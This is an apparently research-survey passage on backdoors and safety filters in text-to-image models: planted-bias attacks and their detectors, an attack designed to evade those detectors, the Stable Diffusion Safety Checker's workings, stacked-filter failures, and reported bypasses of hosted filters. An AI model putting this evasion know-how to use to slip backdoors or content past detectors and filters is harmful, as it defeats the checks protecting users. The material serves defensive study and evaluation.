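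Some metrics need no reference population and no list of features. Vice and colleagues proposed three:

- Distribution bias measures how evenly objects are spread across the captions of many pictures. If one object dominates, the score indicates more bias.
- Jaccard hallucination compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture. It is one minus the number of objects in both, divided by the number in either. If the prompt mentions a person and a coffee and the picture also has a logo, the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.
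- The generative miss rate is the share of pictures that a classifier judges not to match the prompt.

They checked the metrics on models in which they had planted a preference for certain brands. As expected, the spread of objects became less even as the planted bias grew stronger. But a clean model also adds objects nobody asked for, so these scores can show that one model is more skewed than another, but not why. The scores also count only the features that a captioning program mentions, so they miss a red tie if the caption is just "a man at a desk".

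### Searching for an unknown pair of words

Testing for a known bias is easy. Suppose a tester suspects that "president" and "writing" together produce bald men in red ties, which the clean SDXL draws in 12 percent of such pictures and the tampered one in 64.6 percent. The tester generates ten pictures and flags the pair if at least four show the feature. If each picture shows it independently with probability $p$, the chance of a flag is

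$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

This comes to about 97 percent for the tampered model and 2.4 percent for the clean one, which is a good result from only ten pictures. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a check that needs one full picture took about 3.2 seconds on a high-end gaming card. At that speed, testing ten pictures takes about half a minute.

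A tester who does not know the pair has much more work to do. Combining 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs gives a million pairs, and testing them all takes ten million pictures, or about a year on the same card. If the feature appears in 12 percent of clean pictures for every pair, the test produces about 24,000 false alarms.

The false alarms are the easier problem. The tester could generate 50 new pictures for each flagged pair, 1.2 million in all, and keep only the pairs where at least 20 pictures show the feature. Under the same assumption, this would remove practically all the false alarms and would almost never discard the real pair.

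The assumption is wrong because clean rates differ between word pairs. The clean SDXL drew an old person in 43.9 percent of pictures for "Chinese" and "eating". The four-in-ten rule would wrongly flag the clean model on this pair about 71 percent of the time, and generating more pictures would make the mistake more likely, since the true rate is above 40 percent. The tester has to compare the suspect model with the original instead of using a fixed cut-off. About 60 pictures from each model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 43.9 percent and the tampered model's 68.8 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

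Testing single words first is a worthwhile shortcut, though it mostly catches careless attackers. Testing 2,000 words takes 20,000 pictures, which one graphics card can make in under a day. The ten-picture rule would flag "professor" in the tampered model about 94 percent of the time, because that attack also affected the word on its own, but it would flag "president" only about 10 percent of the time.

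All of this assumes the tester knows which feature to count. Naseh and colleagues' image checker had to be given specific questions, such as whether the person was bald. Someone who checked the presidents only for gender and skin colour would miss the ties, even after testing the right pair. The gloomy mood planted by Huang and colleagues has no single visible feature to count.

Naseh and colleagues considered the full search infeasible and tested an easier case where the defender already knows the trigger words. They sorted the latents for 200 prompts about doctors into two groups by similarity. In the tampered model, about 28 percent of the prompts with both triggers fell into one group and 70 percent into the other, compared with 43 and 59 percent in the clean model. The tampered model's split was more uneven, but the clean model's was uneven too, and a defender who knows the trigger words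 could just look at the pictures.

### Catching the trigger when someone types it

Most detectors avoid this search by checking each prompt as a user enters it. The user supplies the trigger without knowing it, so the detector only has to check whether the model is processing that prompt strangely.

Several of them look at cross-attention, which links each word to areas of the picture. In a prompt about a man on a beach, "man" and "beach" normally act on different areas. A backdoor trigger can override the other words, so that their attention maps begin to look alike. One version of a detector called T2IShield measures this by averaging how far each word's map $M^i$ is from the mean map $\bar M$:

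$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^i - \bar M \rVert_F$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, and the double bars stand for the ordinary distance between two grids of numbers. A low $F$ means the maps are unusually similar, so the detector flags the prompt.

UFID varies the prompt slightly, generates 15 pictures and measures how similar they are. The pictures should change with the wording, but a backdoor may keep producing the attacker's image. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it took 47 seconds per prompt in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

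The Dynamic Attention Analysis method tracks the token that marks the end of the prompt, which also summarises the prompt's meaning. Attention moves from this token to the individual words fairly quickly with ordinary prompts, but more slowly with triggered ones. The difference appears within the first few denoising steps, so the check takes less than half a second and can stop the model before it finishes the picture.

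Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, provoke a reaction instead of waiting for one. Their method, SET, multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the model turns them into weights, and measures how much the result changes:

$$D(\lambda) = \text{MSE}\big(\text{softmax}(\lambda S)V,\ \text{softmax}(S)V\big)$$

$V$ holds the information the words contribute, softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one, and MSE is the mean squared difference. SET repeats this with factors that weaken and strengthen attention, and learns the normal range of responses from 1,000 ordinary prompts. The response to a triggered prompt may be larger or smaller than usual, depending on the attack, so SET flags any response outside the normal range.

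Li, Li and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the percentage chance that it rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50. NaviT2I, the one method not described above, hides each word in turn and measures how the model's internal activity changes.

| Detector | Lookalike letter | EvilEdit | Invisible Backdoor Attack | Average of five attacks |
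|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 37.4 | 49.0 | 13.7 | 45.7 |
| T2IShield, covariance version | 99.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | 96.0 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| SET | 99.6 | 83.4 | 92.9 | 95.1 |

Most of the detectors do well on the lookalike letter of Struppek and colleagues, and most do poorly on the two later attacks. SET's lead in AUROC also overstates its advantage in practice, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks prompts, while a working detector needs a threshold for flagging them. With the threshold it learned, SET classified only 64.9 percent of prompts correctly for the Invisible Backdoor Attack, where guessing gives 50 percent.

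Results for the same detector also vary widely between studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the covariance version of T2IShield a score of 81.5 on the Invisible Backdoor Attack, while the table gives 5.5. On a data-poisoning attack called BadT2I, they gave their own method a score of 61.3, while Li, Li and colleagues gave it 97.3. The two groups used different triggers and prompts, so a published score is a poor guide to how well a detector will work against somebody else's backdoor.

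### Backdoors designed to leave fewer signs

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Invisible Backdoor Attack. The same four researchers developed the detectors T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis, so they knew which signs these rely on. Their trigger is a rare sentence structure instead of a particular word. Small changes to the wording disable the trigger, which defeats tests of consistency. During training, they also penalised differences between the model's attention on triggered prompts and on ordinary ones.

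The backdoor worked 97.5 percent of the time. The detectors UFID and T2IShield, which was tested in two versions, caught between 0.5 and 3 percent of the triggered prompts but raised false alarms for 6 to 15 percent of prompts on an untampered Stable Diffusion. An alarm would therefore be slightly better evidence of a clean model than of a backdoored one.

Few people will type a rare sentence structure by chance, so as a trigger it has the same drawback as a lookalike letter. Nothing obvious prevents an attacker from combining everyday trigger words with training that hides the signs, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test this.

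The newest detector, described in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reverses the usual approach by training only on ordinary prompts. A small network learns to predict how attention, the latent and the estimated noise will change from one denoising step to the next, and the detector flags a prompt if the predictions are far off. It classified 96.8 to 99 percent of prompts correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the attack, and 91.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The tests included a backdoor hidden in a LoRA but not the Invisible Backdoor Attack, the hardest case in the table, so they don't show whether the detector would do better than SET on that attack.

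The program can also find the trigger by replacing each word of a flagged prompt with a bland one and checking whether the prediction error drops. This recovered the complete trigger 98.5 percent of the time when it had several words and 89.2 percent when it was a whole sentence. Finding the trigger reduces the million-pair search to a single pair, which a person can check with a few dozen pictures.

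High accuracy in these tests would not guarantee that the detector is useful in practice. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, but in normal use hardly any would. If one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it raises about 200 false alarms for every real one. The detector also needs access to the model's weights, so it can be used on open models but not by customers of a hosted service.

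Most of the backdoors in these comparisons replace an object or the whole picture. A planted demographic bias leaves most of the picture as the user wanted it, so it may disturb the model's attention much less. The same difficulty affects *BlackMirror* (2026), which needs no access to the weights and checks whether the picture deviates from the instruction. This check suits a backdoor that draws a cat when the user asked for a dog. But if the user asks for a president writing a letter and a planted bias makes the president bald, the picture still matches the instruction.

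### Removing a bias after finding it

More training on clean pictures is the simplest remedy, but the biases that Naseh and colleagues planted remained afterwards. Unlearning methods are more targeted because they change the weights to break the link between a trigger and its result, so someone has to identify the trigger or the unwanted feature first. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output, to break the link for text triggers. Earlier defences for models that generate images from noise alone did not work well on models that take prompts.

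*AutoDebias* specifically targets planted bias and tries to find and remove the planted feature. A vision-language model examines a few pictures, lists features that appear suspiciously often and suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap if doctors always wear bandanas. The image model then trains further, with a version of CLIP rewarding the alternatives and penalising the planted feature. Ordinary training steps in between preserve the image model's general ability.

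Cai, Rahman and colleagues planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2 using Naseh and colleagues' method. Their detector identified the bias with 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 31.1 percent for OpenBias, a tool designed for ordinary bias. But the pictures came from prompts that already contained the trigger words, and human annotators had kept only pictures that showed the planted feature. The test shows that a vision-language model can name a strange feature it sees repeatedly, but it didn't cover the harder task of finding the prompts that produce the feature.

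The detector also has a high threshold, since a feature must exceed its expected rate by more than 60 percentage points. If the expected rate is the clean model's rate, only one of Naseh and colleagues' six attacks, the one on doctors, would exceed the threshold on average. The attack on professors would fall short by less than a point. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more of the skew that clean models already have.

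Removal worked well on average. The share of pictures showing the planted feature fell from 86 to 90 percent before removal to 12 to 20 percent after, depending on which of three vision-language models rated them. The abstract calls the remaining bias negligible, which is too generous. For example, by all three models' ratings, at least 40 percent of pictures from the image model with the planted fedora bias still showed fedoras.

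The judges also sometimes disagreed widely. After treatment with a competing method, Unified Concept Editing, the rate for the planted gender bias was 55 percent according to one judge, zero according to another and 95 percent according to the third. At least two of them must have been far off, so a person needs to check a sample of the pictures before anyone declares a model free of planted bias.

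### Has anyone found a planted bias outside the laboratory?

In all of these experiments, researchers built the tampered image models themselves, so the results do not show that anyone has maliciously planted a bias in a publicly shared image model. Wu and colleagues' example of a tampered upload was a language model. No one knows how common planted bias is on model hubs.

No case of planted bias has been established on the model hubs, but this is weak evidence that they are free of it. The detectors' published scores come from backdoors that researchers had planted, and a user who notices too many red ties would probably blame the training data. An unusual trigger word also proves little, since many LoRAs are openly published with one. A practical first survey could compare images from one base model and its most downloaded descendants, using a few hundred common prompts about jobs and public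 figures. It would miss biases set off by rare triggers, but those also reach the fewest people.

Deliberate demographic steering is well documented in Google's Gemini, but Gemini is a hosted product and Google had good intentions. In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew racially diverse groups when they asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or the American founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

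Gemini's steering resembled a planted bias in that users had not asked for it or known about it. Naseh and colleagues suggest that their technique could also make pictures of some professions more representative, so people cannot infer the motive from the method alone. People noticed the Gemini problem quickly because it affected ordinary prompts, produced obvious historical errors and reached a huge number of users of the same system. A bias limited to two words in one of thousands of shared models would have none of those features.

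## How do safety filters on image models work, and how often do they fail?

Google could stop Gemini from drawing people because every request went through Google's servers. Safety filters are more selective and block individual prompts or pictures. Many services use both a prompt filter, which checks the text before the model draws anything, and an image filter, which checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

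### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. The program refuses any prompt that contains one, regardless of context, so a list that includes "shoot" would block a request for a picture of a bamboo shoot.

A text classifier scores the whole prompt rather than checking for listed words, so it can catch a harmful request that contains none of them. Its developers train it on sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the operator chooses the score above which the service refuses a prompt. But classifiers often do badly on kinds of harm missing from their training data, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2026), so a company that changes its policy may have to collect new examples and train the classifier again.

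Another kind of filter measures how close a prompt's meaning is to a harmful concept. Comparing the prompt with one concept at a time can give unstable results, so *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares it with sets of harmless and harmful concepts. A small added network adjusts the output of CLIP's text encoder for this task, while CLIP itself stays unchanged.

A prompt filter cannot catch a harmful picture that comes from a harmless prompt. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave four open models 500 captions of everyday scenes. Their classifier flagged 0.5 percent of the pictures as unsafe, and a manual check confirmed that some of the flagged pictures were unsafe.

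### Checking the finished picture

An image filter can catch those cases because it ignores the prompt. Most image filters are classifiers trained on labelled pictures. Some newer ones give the picture and a written policy to a multimodal language model, which outputs whether the picture breaks the policy. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, although the results depend on how carefully the policy is worded.

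The developers of Stable Diffusion's original Safety Checker hid its list of forbidden concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a text that the Hugging Face user natolambert proposed for the model card in *Add safety module functionality to readme*. But the code was public, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues used it to work out how the filter works in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

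The checker relies on CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, the embedding of a phrase tends to be close to those of pictures that show what it describes. The checker stores 17 embeddings, each made from a short text naming a forbidden concept. When the model finishes a picture, CLIP computes the picture's embedding $v$, and the checker compares it with each stored embedding $c_i$ by cosine similarity:

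$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the picture's embedding were (3, 4) and the concept's were (4, 3), the similarity would be 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The checker discards the picture if its similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold. With a threshold of 0.97, this picture would pass.

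The checker also stores some "special care" concepts, and it lowers the thresholds for all 17 forbidden concepts when the picture is close enough to one of them. If the threshold in the example fell to 0.95, the checker would discard the same picture.

The checker can catch only what its stored concepts cover. Rando and colleagues found that these concepts target sexual content and that the checker does not screen for violence. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues observed that it classifies Pepe the Frog as safe.

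Qu and colleagues tested the checker on pictures they had labelled by hand. It caught 52 percent of the unsafe ones, and 41 percent of the pictures it flagged were safe. Their definition of unsafe covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones, so the test included material the checker wasn't designed to catch. The 52 percent is still a fair measure of how much protection a user gets, though it is a harsh way to judge the checker's design.

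The published figures imply that the checker wrongly flagged about one in seven safe pictures. Many of these came from provocative prompts, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejected the checker as a measuring tool because of its high false positive rate, but described it as suitable for warning users and hiding pictures that might be inappropriate.

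### Who decides whether the filter runs

The Safety Checker is separate from the weights that generate the image, so whoever runs Stable Diffusion decides whether to use it. The developers warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms", which left product builders to add them.

Developers of current open models still keep the filter separate from the weights. The repository for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* includes filters that check both the prompt and the picture for sexual and copyright-infringing content. The non-commercial licence requires users to run filters or review the output by hand, but Black Forest Labs (2026) acknowledged that people can run open models without appropriate safeguards.

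A website that offers an open model to the public can still use any of these filters, and they will protect visitors who don't want to see gore. When someone runs the model at home without filters, the relevant failure rate is how often the model produces harmful content. Fine-tuning the model to produce what filters block can raise that rate.

### Three failure rates for the same model

Three studies measured this unfiltered rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got very different results.

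Qu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion alongside three other early open models: Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an unofficial copy of DALL·E 2. They gave each model 1,434 prompts and generated three pictures per prompt, for a total of 17,208 pictures. The prompts were 500 toxic posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica (a site that collects Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts), 30 that the researchers built from a template, and 500 everyday captions. Their classifier labeled 14.56 percent of all the pictures unsafe, and 18.9 percent of Stable Diffusion's.

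The everyday captions produced over a third of the pictures but hardly any of the unsafe ones. Without them, about 22 percent of the pictures would be unsafe. For the 30 template prompts, which the researchers wrote to provoke unsafe output, the share was 50.6 percent.

In *T2ISafety* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues tested 15 models with 1,787 prompts for what they call toxicity (sexual, hateful, humiliating, violent, illegal and disturbing content), 646 for privacy (including public figures, identity documents and intellectual property) and 236 for fairness. They judged the pictures with ImageGuard, a multimodal model they trained on human-labelled pictures. They report the share of safe pictures, and subtracting it from 100 percent gives the failure rate. For toxicity, this ranged from 17.4 percent for SDXL to 63.7 percent for Vila-u, a model that handles both text and pictures.

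Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. The average failure rate ranged from 77.4 percent for PixArt-alpha to 92.3 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.

| Study | Prompts behind the rate | What counts as a failure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 1,434, over a third of them harmless | an unsafe picture | 18.9% | not tested |
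| Li and colleagues | 1,787 on toxicity | an unsafe picture | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6,432 that had already produced harmful pictures | at least one harmful picture out of two | 79.0% | 82.0% |

SDXL was much safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one of the two newer studies and slightly less safe in the other.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their prompts to make them clearer, tried them on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that did not produce the intended content. This tests filters efficiently, since nearly every remaining prompt is a real threat, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary prompts.

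The way the prompts were chosen also weakens the paper's conclusion that more capable models tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate, but it was also used to help choose the prompts. The conclusion may still be right, because HiDream, a strong model that was not used in the selection, scored 90.3 percent, and a model that follows instructions well should also follow harmful ones. *T2ISafety* shows no such trend, with a toxicity failure rate of 40 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 and 43.2 percent for version 1.4.

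The counting rule matters as well. Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt and counted a failure if either was harmful. If each picture is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the other, the chance of a failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^2$$

For a failure rate of 79 percent, $p$ is about 54 percent. In practice, some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harm, so the rate per picture is probably higher than that, but it can't be more than 79 percent.

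Average failure rates also conceal wide variation between kinds of content. PixArt-alpha failed on 20.8 percent of prompts for explicit pornography and 92.8 percent of those for weapons and conflict. Zhang and colleagues found signs that developers had suppressed sexual content in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 too, but saw no similar effect for other harms. The original Safety Checker also gave priority to sexual content.

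### How the judge and the definition change the rate

People can't label every picture in studies of this size, so a classifier does most of the judging, and its errors become part of the result. If people would call a share $u$ of the pictures unsafe, the share that the classifier flags is

$$\text{flagged share} = u \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe. In a sample of 800 pictures that Qu and colleagues labelled by hand, 27.5 percent were unsafe. At that share, their published accuracy figures imply that the older classifier Q16 would flag 41 percent of the pictures, the Safety Checker 24 percent, and their own classifier 25 percent, so the measured failure rate would depend on which classifier was used.

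The checker flags 24 percent of the pictures as unsafe, which is close to the true share even though it misses almost half of the unsafe ones, because its false alarms happen to make up most of the difference. An accurate total is therefore poor evidence that a checker is accurate on individual pictures.

Safety classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues compared several using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Qu and colleagues' classifier scored 0.94 on its own dataset, 0.50 on a second collection and 0.18 on a set of real photographs. The 0.94 is suspect because Qu and colleagues had reported 0.82 on pictures held back from training. Li and colleagues' test probably included some of the training pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker scored between 0.26 and 0.36 on the three sets. ImageGuard's scores varied less, from 0.68 to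 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues simplified the judge's task by having people list, for each prompt, the visible elements that would make the image harmful. The judge only had to check whether those elements were present, and it was right 91.8 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to score a benchmark, but a filter in use has no such list.

A study's definition of harm can affect its results as much as its choice of judge. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, political images were the largest unsafe category for Stable Diffusion, at 5.8 percent of its output. Excluding them would lower the model's overall unsafe rate from 18.9 percent to between 13 and 15 percent, depending on how many were also unsafe for another reason. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes logos, cartoon characters and political figures in its definition of harm, so a harmless-looking drawing of a politician can count as a failure.

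People also disagree when they use the same definition. For *Unsafe Diffusion*, three researchers labelled the sample independently, and their agreement scored 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Unsafe Diffusion* states that the field lacks an accurate and comprehensive definition of unsafe AI-generated content. The paper's own five categories leave out self-harm, for example.

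### What happens when filters are combined

Since every filter misses something, operators often use several. How much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same things. Suppose that two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful pictures, and the model produces 1,000 such pictures. The first filter lets 100 through. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those and 10 get through, which is 1 percent. If both filters miss the same pictures, the second catches none of the 100, and the combined miss rate is still 10 percent. In general,

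$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the important one, and testing each filter separately doesn't reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time and then all together. A word list and a text classifier check the prompt. A classifier designed to detect sexual content and Q16, which is meant to detect inappropriate pictures more generally, check the picture. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful picture. It omits the text classifier's average because the published figure does not match the category results.

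| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Political figures | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Word list | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Text classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 30.7 | – |
| Sexual-content image classifier | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
| Q16 image classifier | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
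| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

Combining the filters worked very well for pornography but barely improved on the word list for political figures. The word list alone let 17.8 percent of those prompts through, and adding three more filters reduced this to 17.7 percent. The text classifier by itself cut the rate from 91.4 to 30.7 percent. If its errors had been independent of the word list's, the two together would have let about 6 percent through, but it seems to have missed nearly all the prompts that the word list missed.

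Each image classifier covered a narrow range of content. The one for sexual content caught almost none of the bloody pictures, while Q16 caught most of those but little of the pornography. Neither caught many logos. A service that relied on only one of them could still let most harmful pictures through.

Zhang and colleagues' word list did surprisingly well. In Qu and colleagues' test, removing every prompt that contained any of 66 words only lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 14.56 to 9.34 percent. Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of writing their list specifically for the benchmark's categories, because existing lists were too narrow, and of testing it on rewritten prompts that stated the harmful content plainly. The 11.9 percent is probably close to the best a word list can do, and a user trying to get past it would not write so plainly.

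Such a user can exploit differences in how the filter and the generator interpret a prompt. The filter scores the prompt with its own list or network, while the picture depends on the generator's text encoder, and the two generally learned from different data. A prompt can therefore get a harmless score and still produce a harmful picture. An image filter may then catch the picture, but image filters also miss some harmful pictures, as the table shows.

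The experiment does not measure how often filters block legitimate requests. Every prompt in the benchmark is meant to be harmful, so a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. Adding a filter can also increase false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 5 percent of harmless requests will together block 9.75 percent if their errors are independent, but only 5 percent if they block the same requests. An operator deciding whether to add a filter needs to test the combination on both harmful and ordinary prompts.

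### Filters on hosted services

A company that runs a hosted service can reuse its filters from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the model's main protections have the same foundations as those for version 1.5. The company can also filter the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that help keep harmful and sensitive material out of that data.

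Filters on hosted models still fail. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reported in October that researchers had obtained explicit images from recent hosted OpenAI and Google models.

Updating a hosted filter after a failure does not always prevent another. In June 2026, the British security firm Mindgard said it had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised pictures, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC published the story, but the researchers then said they had found other ways to get such pictures.

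## How many shared models are built to make what the filters block?

People who run an open model at home can download one that someone else has already trained to draw what hosted services refuse, so they don't need to trick a filter. In a September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues read model descriptions on eight hubs and counted 23,947 purpose-built harmful models, dating from October 2022 to May 2026. About 95 percent were LoRAs. The total depends heavily on how they searched and what they counted as harmful.

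### How the search worked

The hubs were Civitai, CivArchive, Hugging Face, LiblibAI, ModelScope, SeaArt, Shakker and TensorArt. All except CivArchive publish content rules. Two experts read the rules independently and grouped everything that at least one hub prohibits or restricts into ten categories, with 17 subcategories. The researchers then took 99 search terms from the rules, about ten per category, and entered them into each hub's search engine.

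Discarding other kinds of file left 42,906 checkpoints and LoRAs. The language model GPT-5 examined each one's title, tags, description and sample pictures, and kept the 28,948 that clearly make images from text. It then used the same material to judge which subcategories each model was advertised for. A model entered the final count if it got the highest confidence score for at least one subcategory.

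Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's harm labels with human labels for 500 models. They found that 88 percent of the labels GPT-5 gave were correct, and that it gave 94 percent of the labels it should have. If the same error rates held for whole models, the corrected total would be about 22,500, so these errors affect the total much less than the choice of what to search for.

Labeling mistakes matter more in the small categories. Only 20 models in the study have the label for political misinformation, so a few mistakes would change that figure a lot. In one case, GPT-5 treated a developer's request not to use a model for political manipulation as evidence that the model was meant for it. GPT-5 also mistook a copyright disclaimer for evidence of infringement.

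### What the descriptions advertise

Sexual content was the most common category, at 75.74 percent of the models. Intellectual property infringement followed at 37.85 percent, and violence, gore and horror at 3.91 percent. The shares overlap because 14,921 models have more than one label. The table gives the counts for ten of the 17 subcategories and how many of the seven hubs with published rules restrict each one.

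| Advertised content | Models | Hubs restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 3 |
| Explicit anatomy, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 | 4 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 | 7 |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 | 3 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 7 |
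| Cruel violence and abuse | 731 | 4 |
| Political misinformation | 20 | 5 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 | 7 |

The first row matters most for interpreting the total. Only LiblibAI, ModelScope and SeaArt restrict sexualised poses, angles and props, while Civitai and Hugging Face, the best-known hubs, do not. A model can therefore count as harmful even if it is fully allowed on the site that hosts it. Much of what such models generate is lawful adult content in many countries.

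The infringement label means only that GPT-5 classified a model's description as advertising protected material, such as a cartoon character. No court has examined these models, and some owners may not object to fan art of their characters.

Only one model in the table advertised hate, harassment or extremism, probably because people who share such models avoid describing them in words that a hub prohibits. Technical difficulty can't explain the low count, since Wu and colleagues needed only 20 pictures to make Stable Diffusion draw an antisemitic caricature. The study measures what developers advertise, so it is a good guide to how many models make pornography, where advertising attracts users, but a poor guide to models whose purpose people would rather hide.

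### What the total does and does not count

Dividing 23,947 by the 28,948 image models that the search found gives 83 percent, but this is not the share of all shared models that are harmful. The search terms came from lists of restricted content, so they would have returned mostly restricted content on any hub. The study does not report how many ordinary models the same hubs offer.

Wang and colleagues also counted each version and each copy of a model separately. If a developer publishes three versions of a LoRA on Civitai and CivArchive lists all three, that adds six to the total. The number of distinct models must therefore be smaller than 23,947, perhaps much smaller.

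Other choices lower the count. The search covered eight hubs and no private channels, and it could find only models whose listings matched the search terms. Some developers disguise sensitive words in a model's name to evade keyword moderation. The researchers found 66 models with disguised names by reading through the names they had already collected, and others presumably never turned up in the search. They call their total a lower bound, which is fair for listings that fit their definition, but the number of distinct models that most people would consider harmful could still be lower.

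The download figures need even more caution. Models averaged 8,801 downloads each, which implies about 209 million in all, and one sexual-content model had 19 million. But over 90 percent of the total comes from CivArchive's listings, which averaged 23,023 downloads each, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. CivArchive mostly links to files on other sites, so its counts probably come from those sites, and the total may include the same downloads more than once.

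### Do the models do what they advertise?

Wang and colleagues checked the descriptions by generating pictures with 170 of the models, chosen to cover every subcategory, and with 18 of the general-purpose models that the shared models were built on. They gave each model the same 34 harmful prompts, two per subcategory, from Li and colleagues' *T2ISafety*. A multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL, then scored each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed with people's about as well as two people's scores agreed with each other.

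Across all 34 prompts, the purpose-built models scored 3.12, hardly more than the base models' 3.07. The purpose-built models scored 3.42 on prompts about the subject each model was advertised for. Adding the developer's trigger words to those prompts raised the score to 3.49.

This supports the descriptions, though the difference of about 0.4 points is modest on a five-point scale. It is small largely because the base models already scored above the midpoint. They have few built-in safeguards when no filter is running, so specialised training has limited room to make the average picture worse.

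The comparison is also uneven, because the base models' score covers all 34 prompts, while the 3.42 covers only the prompts that match each model's subject. A fairer test would score the base models on the same matching prompts. Zhang and colleagues found signs that developers had suppressed sexual content in SDXL, so the base models might do worse on sexual prompts than on others, and the true gain on sexual prompts could be larger than 0.4. The gain on violent prompts could be smaller.

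Developers publish trigger words for about 77 percent of the models. Over a quarter of those triggers are barely related in meaning to the model's description or the harmful content it advertises. One developer used their own username as the trigger for 74 models, most of them pornographic. A prompt filter that looks for harmful words would not block a username.

Only 45 of the 1,141 checkpoints included Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, which filters finished pictures, and the descriptions of eight of those 45 explained how to turn it off.

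### Models of identifiable people

A LoRA of a particular person mainly adds that person's face, which a harmfulness score can't capture. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such models on Civitai while the site still allowed them. They listed every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader by the end of 2024, after checking that the tag nearly always meant photorealistic pictures of a real person. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total.

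Four-fifths of the models were LoRAs. The first appeared in November 2022, and by December 2024 people were uploading almost 2,400 a month. A small group uploaded many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

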